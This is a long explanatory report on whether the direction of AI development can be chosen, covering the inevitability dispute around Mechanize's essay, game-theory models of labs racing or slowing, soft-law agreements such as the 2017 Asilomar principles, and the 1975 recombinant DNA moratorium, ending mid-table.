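# Choosing AI's Direction: The Inevitability Dispute, the 2017 Asilomar Principles and What Later Agreements Achieved

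## What it means to choose a technology's direction

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, companies, governments and campaign groups have repeatedly tried to agree in writing on how people should develop and use it. Many of the results are principles documents, which are published lists of general norms, usually without legal force. The best known early list is the *AI Principles*, a set of 23 that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published after a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017.

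Writing such a list makes sense only if people have some say in where a technology goes, and scholars dispute how much they have. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path people cannot much alter, so society has to adapt to it. The opposing view, called the social shaping of technology, is that interests, institutions and values influence which technologies people build and in what form. Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling, who study technology policy, argue for social shaping. They wrote in an essay for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, that power over social choices in technology decides the future and that determinism is a convenient belief for those who hold that power (as reported by the University of Sussex in *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*, 2026).

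### Whether, how fast and which way

Arguments about the future of AI often mix three questions: whether anyone should build advanced AI, how fast, and in what form and for whose benefit. A town deciding on a new road faces the same three. It can reject the road or delay it for ten years. If it builds now, it still has to choose a route, which determines whose fields are paved over and whose journeys get shorter.

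*Which way?* (Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre, 2018) argues that public debate about technology mostly neglects its direction. Policymakers ask "how much?", "how fast?" and "what risk?", but neglect "which way?", "who says?" and "why?". Talk of "forging ahead" or "falling behind" assumes a single track, whereas the essay argues that innovation can take different directions. Its examples include renewable energy and sustainable farming, which activist groups pioneered, often against opposition from institutions close to mainstream science. It also cites civil nuclear power as a direction that others chose, since its design traditions still reflect military priorities. These examples make a good case that people can steer technology, but they don't show how often steering works, because the essay doesn't count the movements that tried and failed.

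Stirling later borrowed a distinction from physics. *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (2024) describes innovation as a vector, which has a direction as well as a size, and argues that much policy mistakenly treats it as a scalar, which has only a size. Driving innovation harder towards a goal that someone has already fixed is different from steering it among several possible goals. A government that doubles its AI budget has certainly driven innovation, but it may not have steered it.

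Someone can think that advanced AI is certain to arrive but that its speed and form are still open. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds roughly this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted developers to steer it and slow down. He argued that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like those of a dice roll. Of his two objections to a pause, only infeasibility bears on determinism, since calling a pause undesirable is an opinion about which choice to make. Amodei's company sells AI, which is a reason to test the infeasibility claim against evidence other than his word.

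The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence treats whether to build AI as an open question only for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Signatories call for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and strong public support. A person could sign the statement and still want better software for reading X-rays, so anyone asking whether to build AI needs to specify which kind.

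Pace and direction also affect each other. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued for slowing down partly to give researchers time to make AI systems safe and the public time to deliberate. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Stirling and colleagues complain that an obsession with speed crowds out the question of direction. This doesn't really conflict with Amodei's argument, because they are objecting to pressure to accelerate.

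### How groups choose, and why they fail to

A group makes a collective choice when it reaches a decision through a procedure that combines its members' views, such as a vote, a negotiation or a law. If thirty households in a block of flats vote on repainting the stairwell, sixteen can approve it under majority rule. If the house rules require three quarters, approval takes twenty-three votes, so eight objectors can block it.

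That required share is the agreement threshold, and raising it above a majority favors the default option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only procedure that handles every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when voters change their minds. A three-quarters rule with the old paint as the default does not treat the options alike. Unequal treatment is sometimes justified, as when a court presumes innocence. At a conference that votes on principles, the default is to leave a principle out, so a principle may be missing from the final list only because a minority disliked it.

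With three or more options, the order of voting can also affect the result. Suppose a third of a committee ranks wording X first, Y second and Z third, another third ranks them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Different two-thirds majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the chair puts X against Y first and the winner against Z, Z wins. If the chair starts with Y against Z, X wins, so the chair can pick the result without cheating. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

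A group can also agree completely about the best outcome and still not reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a collective action problem as one in which everyone would do better if all cooperated than if nobody did, but conflicting interests threaten to leave everyone worse off. In David Hume's example from 1739–40, two neighbours who own a wet meadow can agree to drain it because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand owners cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

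Two rival AI companies might each rank the possible outcomes this way, from best to worst: racing ahead while the other slows down, both slowing down, both racing, and slowing down alone. Each company then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would prefer that they both slow down. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told employees in September 2026 that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

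Whether companies rank the outcomes this way is an empirical question, and the remedy depends on the answer. A company that expected a race to end in catastrophe might prefer to hold back even if no others did. If two friends miss each other because they went to different cathedrals, they have a coordination problem, and a phone call fixes it. Information is not enough to solve a collective action problem, because the parties' interests conflict. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes proposed, as a solution, a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace.

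No single authority governs the world's AI developers, and most agreements about AI have been soft law, meaning rules or recommendations that states or companies accept but no court can directly enforce. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* describes a database of 634 such AI programmes from 2001 to 2019. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019, and governments had created 36% of the total. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism. The database predates most of the agreements of the 2020s, and a mechanism on paper may do nothing, but the figure gives an idea of how many programmes relied on goodwill. Instead of penalties, soft law depends on reputation, public scrutiny and companies' internal rules, according to BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*.

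A party can "support" a text by endorsing it or by adopting it. Endorsing a text means signing it, while a body adopts a text by making it its own official position or rule. For example, residents endorse a lower speed limit when they sign a petition for it, and the council adopts the limit when it votes it through. Amodei was among the researchers who signed the Asilomar principles, years before Anthropic existed, and his signature committed no company to anything. Adoption does not guarantee enforcement, since a body can adopt a text that is only advice.

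### Who can bind whom

A statement by experts, such as the Asilomar principles, binds nobody. Signatories may feel some obligation in their own work, but they cannot commit their employers or governments.

Intergovernmental recommendations come from standing organisations with formal procedures. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, issues Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding but which adhering countries are expected to do their best to follow. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is therefore not legally binding. It also calls on companies to apply its principles, though companies have no vote in the OECD Council. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted, likewise provides for them to apply it "on a voluntary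 basis".

A summit declaration is looser still. Governments at the meeting are asked to sign a statement of shared aims, any of them can decline, and often no permanent staff remains to follow up.

A company can carry out its own pledge because it controls its laboratories, but it can usually drop the pledge too. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither could commit a third company. Amodei added that some kinds of coordination between competitors face legal obstacles and would need government support.

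A public campaign declaration asks people other than its signatories to act. The Statement on Superintelligence has drawn more than 100,000 signatures, but almost none of the signatories has a superintelligence project to cancel, so their numbers matter only if legislators take notice. Of the bodies involved, only legislatures can routinely bind companies that never agreed to anything, so several efforts to direct AI end by asking for a law.

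### Five questions for every case

The cases differ a good deal in size and ambition, and five questions make them comparable.

1. Who drafted the text? Drafters decide what everyone else gets to vote on. Before the 2017 conference its organisers reviewed reports on AI, compiled a long list of views and tried to distil it into principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

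2. Who could vote? A group may consult widely and decide narrowly. More than fifty experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society helped prepare the OECD text, but the OECD Council adopted it. UNESCO's preamble acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries have been underrepresented in debate about AI ethics.

3. How much agreement did a proposal need? If everyone must consent, drafters have a reason to choose wording that nobody minds. A lower bar allows sharper wording and leaves more people outside the agreement.

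4. Can anyone check compliance? This depends heavily on wording. The OECD principle that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" gives an inspector little to measure. A promise to admit named evaluators is easy to check, because they are either in the building or not. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Checking matters most where there is a collective action problem, since a company will hesitate to hold back if it cannot see whether its rivals are doing so.

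5. What changed afterwards? This is the hardest to answer. A law that follows a declaration might have come anyway, so the useful evidence is a decision that someone would have made differently without the text. Bodies also tend to mark their own work. The OECD's 2024 review of its Recommendation concluded that it was a significant and useful reference for national policymaking, and the committee that wrote the review had also proposed the Recommendation.

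### Chronology

- February 1975: Biologists meeting at Asilomar agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, and so end most of a voluntary moratorium, an agreed temporary halt.
- January 2017: The Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar, a sequel to one in Puerto Rico in 2015 according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre that took part, produces the 23 AI principles.
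- May 2019: The OECD Council adopts its Recommendation on AI; by its May 2024 revision the text has 47 adherents, including the European Union, as the OECD (2024) announced.
- November 2021: UNESCO's General Conference adopts its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- July 2023: Seven AI companies announce voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- October 2023: Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, publish principles for a chatbot that about 1,000 Americans helped to write.
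- November 2023: Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, issue the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit; "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the time.
- February 2025: The Paris summit issues a declaration that the United States and Britain decline to sign.
- Autumn 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes the Statement on Superintelligence.
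- February 2026: India hosts the next summit in the series, in New Delhi.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace at the frontier, with backing from Altman and from Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company; in November Amodei follows with an outline for legislation.

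## Is the path of AI already fixed?

In October 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, made a case for technological determinism about AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that AI companies face a false choice between building agents, which in this essay means AI systems that do a whole job without human help, and building tools that help people do their jobs. The founders expect agents to be so much more useful than tools that somebody is bound to build them, so a company can only decide whether to hurry that along or wait for others to do it.

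If full automation is inevitable, a principles document can at best change when it arrives. Several writers published replies to the argument for inevitability, and one of them is also a technological determinist.

### The argument in steps

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. The founders call this web of dependencies the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

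2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention, and often several people do. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries were the exceptions. The founders' AI example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available by their estimate.

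3. Societies that have never met develop similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, after more than 10,000 years of separate history. The founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

4. Physical limits and economic incentives leave little room for choice. People can restrict a technology that has a good substitute, as Americans did with nuclear power while they still had coal and gas. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.

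5. AI offers such advantages because a machine can in principle do any task. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Full automation will therefore come whatever anyone prefers.

The founders add that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and medical cures. They close by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

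They claim less than their title suggests. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. So they accept that people can affect how fast AI arrives, and treat only whether it arrives and what form it takes as settled. Even there, they write that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies in "roughly" the same order, which could leave room for a good deal of political choice.

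### Whether inventions come in a fixed order

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner asked a similar question almost sixty years earlier and gave a similar answer with more reservations. He believed that the steam mill had to come after the hand mill. His evidence was that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, that technology seldom leaps ahead (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible decades later.

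He also suggested that inventions come in an order because inventors are limited by the knowledge and industry of their day. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam device in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful steam engine needed large, accurate iron cylinders, and in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble getting a piston to fit.

Heilbroner thought this made his view plausible but did not prove it. He knew of no empirical studies of the question. He also warned that anyone looking back at a sequence of events can easily conclude that each one had to lead to the next.

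Everyone in the Mechanize dispute accepts that inventions build on earlier ones. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), the most detailed of the replies, points out that this fixes only part of the order in which inventions can appear. Tools for defending computer networks could not come before networks, but they could come before tools for attacking them. Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which wants to build AI to help individual people compete with automation, so he too has a commercial interest in the dispute.

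Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, Gray would have invented the telephone. But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence of what a whole society could leave undone, because Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law and for the same customers. The founders' list also contains only things that people invented, since an idea that everyone passed over leaves no rival patent filings.

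Isolated societies make a better test, since they share no institutions. The founders list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago replies that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but travelled them on foot. Some historians blame a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago rejects this explanation because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of having them pull carts.

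Whoever is right about the llamas, people knew of a useful device and left it almost unused for centuries. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that technologies appear promptly once they become possible. It is weaker evidence of choice, because Drago cites nobody who considered the cart and rejected it.

Heilbroner's essay also contains evidence against the claim that problems have one efficient solution. He quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who in 1952 counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner used the count to argue for a fixed sequence of inventions, because those with the same purpose tended to arrive in clusters. But it also means that people who wanted to fly had a choice of methods.

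### Refusing a technology or redirecting it

Step four matters more for AI policy than the first three, since people could learn how to build something and then agree not to build it. The founders support this step with historical examples. Catholic monarchs censored printing presses and still could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. Many countries acquired nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread.

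In the first three cases, one side was trying to keep a technology from others who wanted it. Those failures are weak evidence about whether rivals who all expect to lose from a race can agree to hold back. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the record there is mixed, because most countries have none.

The founders acknowledge that human cloning looks like a counterexample, since it has been feasible for about a generation and the world has held back. They answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so the world gave up little by holding back. This answer is reasonable up to a point, but Drago calls the founders' position unfalsifiable because whenever people hold back a technology, a determinist can conclude that its advantages must not have been decisive.

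Mechanize's claim could be made testable by judging a technology's advantage before looking at whether it spread. If experts rated a technology as feasible, cheap and enormously profitable, and countries then kept it off the market for fifty years, that would count against the claim. The claim would gain support if every technology with such a rating spread within a decade or two despite serious attempts to stop it. Neither Mechanize nor Drago carries out this test.

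Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power while it was still uncompetitive, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and renewables came to match fossil fuels on cost. The founders could reply that they expect people to have choices in energy because it has substitutes. But renewables became a competitive substitute only because people decided to pay for them early. Whether a technology has a rival depends partly on earlier decisions, which weakens the founders' distinction between technologies people can refuse and those they can't.

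Drago wants AI developers to do the same with AI that helps people instead of replacing them. He proposes systems that learn from one person's knowledge and work only for that person, AI cheap enough for small groups to run on their own equipment, and superhuman systems for narrow problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He expects workers who fear for their jobs to pay for such AI, and he thinks many customers would help the makers improve the products quickly.

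He admits that he cannot guarantee success, and part of his evidence is out of date. He relied on how clumsy AI agents were in 2025, but by late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The founders' cleaning example becomes more persuasive as agents improve, because a tool that needs a human operator can work only as fast as the operator allows.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) separated the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design. He used "naive technological determinism" for the idea that technology develops purely by its own internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. He countered it with cases in which a technology's design served somebody's interests.

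In the mid-1880s, for example, Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings than the old process, at higher cost. But unskilled men could run them, and McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. By the time he abandoned the machines three years later, the union was gone.

Winner takes this as evidence that efficiency doesn't always decide which machines people install. A determinist could answer that the inefficient machines lasted only three years. Both are right, depending on the period one looks at, because three years was long enough to destroy a union but is a short time in the history of metal casting.

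Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is harder for both sides to explain. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut growers' costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Nobody seems to have planned this, as a determinist would expect. But a public university did the research, and the state could have paid for different research instead. Lawyers for farmworkers sued the university for spending tax money on a few private interests.

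Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999), in *The social shaping of technology*, collected work of this kind on factory, household, reproductive and military technology. They complained that social scientists had studied the effects of technology far more than what shapes it. They look for evidence in the history of particular designs, asking what alternatives engineers had, who paid, and whose needs the winning version met. Such histories are good at showing that a machine could have taken another form, but they are less suited to showing that a society could have gone a century without that kind of machine, which is closer to what Mechanize denies.

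### When the end is fixed but the route is open

Two of the replies accept much of the founders' premise but reject their conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean* is by a self-described technodeterminist who thinks that how a society produces things largely predicts what kind of society it will be. Rice needs shared irrigation, for instance, so rice-growing communities have to cooperate more than wheat-growing ones. A person can believe that technology shapes society in this way without believing that technology develops along a fixed path. The view also gives the writer a reason to worry that if AI lets governments stop depending on their citizens' work, little will make them treat those citizens well.

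The writer then responds to the founders' image of the stream. Plenty of the world's water is in clouds, mountain lakes and glaciers rather than at the bottom of the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The human equivalents include the Amish, who still live without much modern technology, and Francis of Assisi, who gave away everything he owned. These examples don't rebut the argument from competition. The Amish live inside a powerful state that has no wish to conquer them, and the writer concedes that in a feudal age a less efficient society would have fallen to its neighbours.

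The comparison with the end of the British Empire is more useful. The writer believes that the United States, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually, because Britain was too small to hold them. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died when India became independent. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that where you end up depends on how you got there. Even a person in 1940 who was certain that India would become independent still had a great deal to decide about how it would happen.

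senyakk, in *human agency at stake*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further towards Mechanize and agrees that automation is inevitable. The essay answers a colleague who had argued that a few people and events can send technological history in very different directions. senyakk thinks that such accidents affect only the timing. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but it lacked good propulsion and life support, and navies did not use submarines in combat until almost two centuries later. What people can control, on this view, is how widely they apply a technology and for whose benefit. senyakk concludes that most people lack influence because a few owners control the technology, and that humanity should take ownership of what it produces.

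These two claims are difficult to reconcile. Taking AI companies into common ownership would require enormous collective action, probably more than an agreement to slow AI development would. If people can achieve common ownership, it is hard to see why they could never agree to slow down.

### How competition makes technology look independent

In *Technology*, the historian Leo Marx (2010) thought the word itself misleads people. "Technology", in the sense of machines and know-how in general, caught on in the United States only around 1900. People now make it the subject of active verbs, as when they say the cotton-picking machine transformed the South and sent black farm workers to northern cities. Marx objected that this treats the machine as the cause and draws attention away from the economic and political relations behind the upheaval. He thought the habit also made citizens feel politically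 powerless. He drew his evidence from how people talk, and he tested claims about technology by checking whether they still held once the people involved were included.

Mechanize's founders write that autonomous agents "will inevitably be created", without saying who will create them. A version that names the creators might be that AI companies will build agents because each expects to lose business to the others if it doesn't. This version doesn't depend on a mysterious force and may well be true, so Marx's criticism improves the determinist's argument here but doesn't refute it.

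In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that competition can steer technology even though people choose what to adopt. Countries and companies that turn down a useful technology risk losing territory or customers to those that adopt it. Over long periods, competition rewards the same choices again and again, so technology seems to advance by itself. Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. A historian who studies one factory will find managers and unions fighting over a design, while someone who compares many countries over centuries may find that nearly all of them ended up with factories.

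If Dafoe's account is correct, technology should spread faster where competition is fiercer. Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that this is true of countries. When more intense competition makes leaders fear attack or coercion by other states, they argue, leaders adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology. Their study concerns the adoption of technology that mostly comes from abroad, so it bears only indirectly on who invents what. But it treats competition as something that rises and falls, and if the pressure comes from competition, reducing competition should reduce the pressure.

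Heilbroner concluded from the history of capitalism that determinism described a particular period, when markets had freed technical change but institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. Mechanize's founders share his belief that technology develops in a sequence, but they treat the lack of control as permanent.

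### "If we don't, someone else will"

People who work on a risky technology often defend themselves by saying that if they stopped, someone else would do the same work. The founders make this argument when they say their only real choice is to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. The argument assumes that a replacement will turn up and will produce the same result at nearly the same time.

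The second assumption is doubtful in AI, at least on Drago's account. He describes a field with so few top researchers that Meta reportedly offered one of them a billion dollars and then had to add five hundred million. If talent is that scarce, companies will not quickly find an equal replacement for a researcher who stays away. Drago also says that anyone who thought automation was inevitable would have no need to recruit. This isn't quite fair, because the founders say openly that they want to speed it up. But if hiring engineers speeds up automation, engineers can delay it by declining the job.

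Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what is coming. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, guessed there was a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. A society facing that could make good use of a few extra years. Delay also does harm, and *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of people dying in car crashes that self-driving cars would have prevented. It still tells Mechanize's founders not to pretend that they are "innocent agents of gravity". People who speed up a dangerous technology are responsible for doing so, even if it was coming anyway.

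The argument has a further weakness when everyone uses it. Each company can point to the others and be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but this does not settle what they could do together, as an example with two laboratories shows.

### An example with two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them, with A's score first.

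| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is the better move either way, as with the two rival companies described earlier, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

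In this example, the fact that neither laboratory can stop the race alone does not mean that the two cannot stop it together. If one stopped, its score would drop from 2 to 1 and its rival would carry on. If both stopped, both scores would rise from 2 to 3. An observer who saw only the race's result, or one laboratory's failed attempt to stop alone, might still conclude that nothing could have stopped the race.

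Now suppose both laboratories accept inspections, and a laboratory loses 2 points if inspectors find it racing. A laboratory that races alone then scores 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both slowed down. If both race, each scores 0, and either could get 1 by slowing down. Slowing down is now the best move whatever the other laboratory does, so both slow down and neither is penalized.

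Racing is worth 1 extra point in the original table, so the expected penalty must be more than 1 to deter it. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch a racing laboratory more than half the time. If they catch it only a quarter of the time, the expected loss is half a point and both laboratories go back to racing.

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. Suppose there is no penalty, but a lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4. That might happen if governments refused to buy from a company that broke the agreement, or if a company came to believe that racing was dangerous to itself. Now if B slows, A does best to slow too, since 3 is more than 2.5. But if B races, A should still race, since 2 is more than 1. It is stable for both companies to slow or for both to race, and which outcome they get depends on trust.

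Slowing down is better for A only if A thinks the probability that B will slow down, *q*, is greater than two thirds. A's expected score is 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* if it slows and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q* if it races. In the original table, no amount of trust in B makes slowing better, because racing scores 1 point more at every value of *q*.

Mechanize's founders could accept all this and reply that nobody will ever set up the inspections or change the rewards. That is a prediction about institutions, and the physics of computing and the order of inventions don't settle it. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* criticises their essay on this ground. Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but argues that its ability to act together could change and that the founders ignore this. He may be too hopeful. Past attempts at joint restraint, from the 1974 moratorium on some genetic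 research onwards, are better evidence about that trend than any table of invented numbers.

### What the example leaves out

Real agreements on AI would involve more than two parties. Suppose there are ten laboratories, a single racer would spoil the agreement for the rest, and each laboratory thinks that any other is 95% likely to keep its word. If those chances are independent, the probability that all nine others keep their word is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63%. That is below the two thirds that the second version of the game required, so ten fairly trustworthy laboratories could still race.

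Secrecy makes this worse, because a laboratory could announce a pause and continue the work under another name, and a country might refuse to admit inspectors. Even honest laboratories might disagree about what counts as slowing down, for instance whether it covers research on cheaper training methods as well as the training of larger models. The example omits these difficulties because it assumes that racing and slowing are easy to tell apart.

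The table also assumes that both laboratories prefer a joint slowdown to a race, and some laboratories may not. The founders of Mechanize think full automation would do so much good that people should hurry it along. If laboratory B agreed, it might score a race at 3.5 instead of 2. B would then prefer racing together to slowing together, and no bargain would appeal to both sides. Inspectors alone could not fix that. A would have to persuade B that the dangers were greater than B thought, offer B something in return for slowing down, or ask a government to impose a limit on both.

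## The 1975 Asilomar conference and other technologies held back

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain genetic experiments, and their colleagues complied for seven months. This pause is the best-known case of researchers agreeing to hold back, and the organisers of the 2017 AI conference reused the meeting place and much of the format of the 1975 Asilomar conference that followed it. The pause also shows how real laboratories behaved in roughly the position of A and B in the example above.

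### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and in 1971 he prepared to join its DNA to genes from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. He and his colleagues also considered putting the hybrid into live *E. coli*. That June his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry genes from a tumour virus into people's intestines. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it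 wrote its rules for such experiments.

Berg could stop only his own experiment. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way, which made recombinant DNA much easier to produce. When Boyer described the enzyme's uses at a conference in June 1973, participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge, and he met with a few colleagues in April 1974.

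In the resulting letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories asked researchers only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would suffer.

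Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen signed, although they were among the leaders in the field and had a good deal to lose. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun. Others grumbled, including the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who wrote to *Nature* that he wished the Americans had been less pompous. But researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

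### How the conference reached agreement

The promised meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Counts of participants range from about 140 to 150. Berg chose the final list, which consisted almost entirely of molecular biologists, about 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. The lawyer Harold Green recalled in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five non-scientists invited. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file nothing until the meeting ended.

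The organisers limited the agenda to accidents, excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Katja Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of AI. The group Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

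For two days the scientists argued over which experiments were dangerous. They had little evidence, because they had stopped the experiments that would have supplied it. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted what he called biological containment. As well as sealing the laboratory, researchers could work with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside it. Those who wanted to resume work could offer this safeguard to those who were afraid of the research, and one group stayed up that night sketching a safer virus.

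On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and liability, and one of them said that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

The organising committee spent that night writing a statement. The next morning somebody asked whether participants would vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he would prefer something less formal. Brenner forced a vote anyway on whether "the pause is over" and work should proceed with safeguards, and hands went up all over the room. Just before lunch Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he hadn't seen. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but since changed his mind. Nobody seems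 to have set a threshold for agreement beforehand, but the majority was so large that it hardly mattered. The drafters had a lot of influence over what participants were voting on.

The main rule in the published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and colleagues expected the estimates to be rough at first and to improve. The table gives examples of how they applied the rule.

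| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
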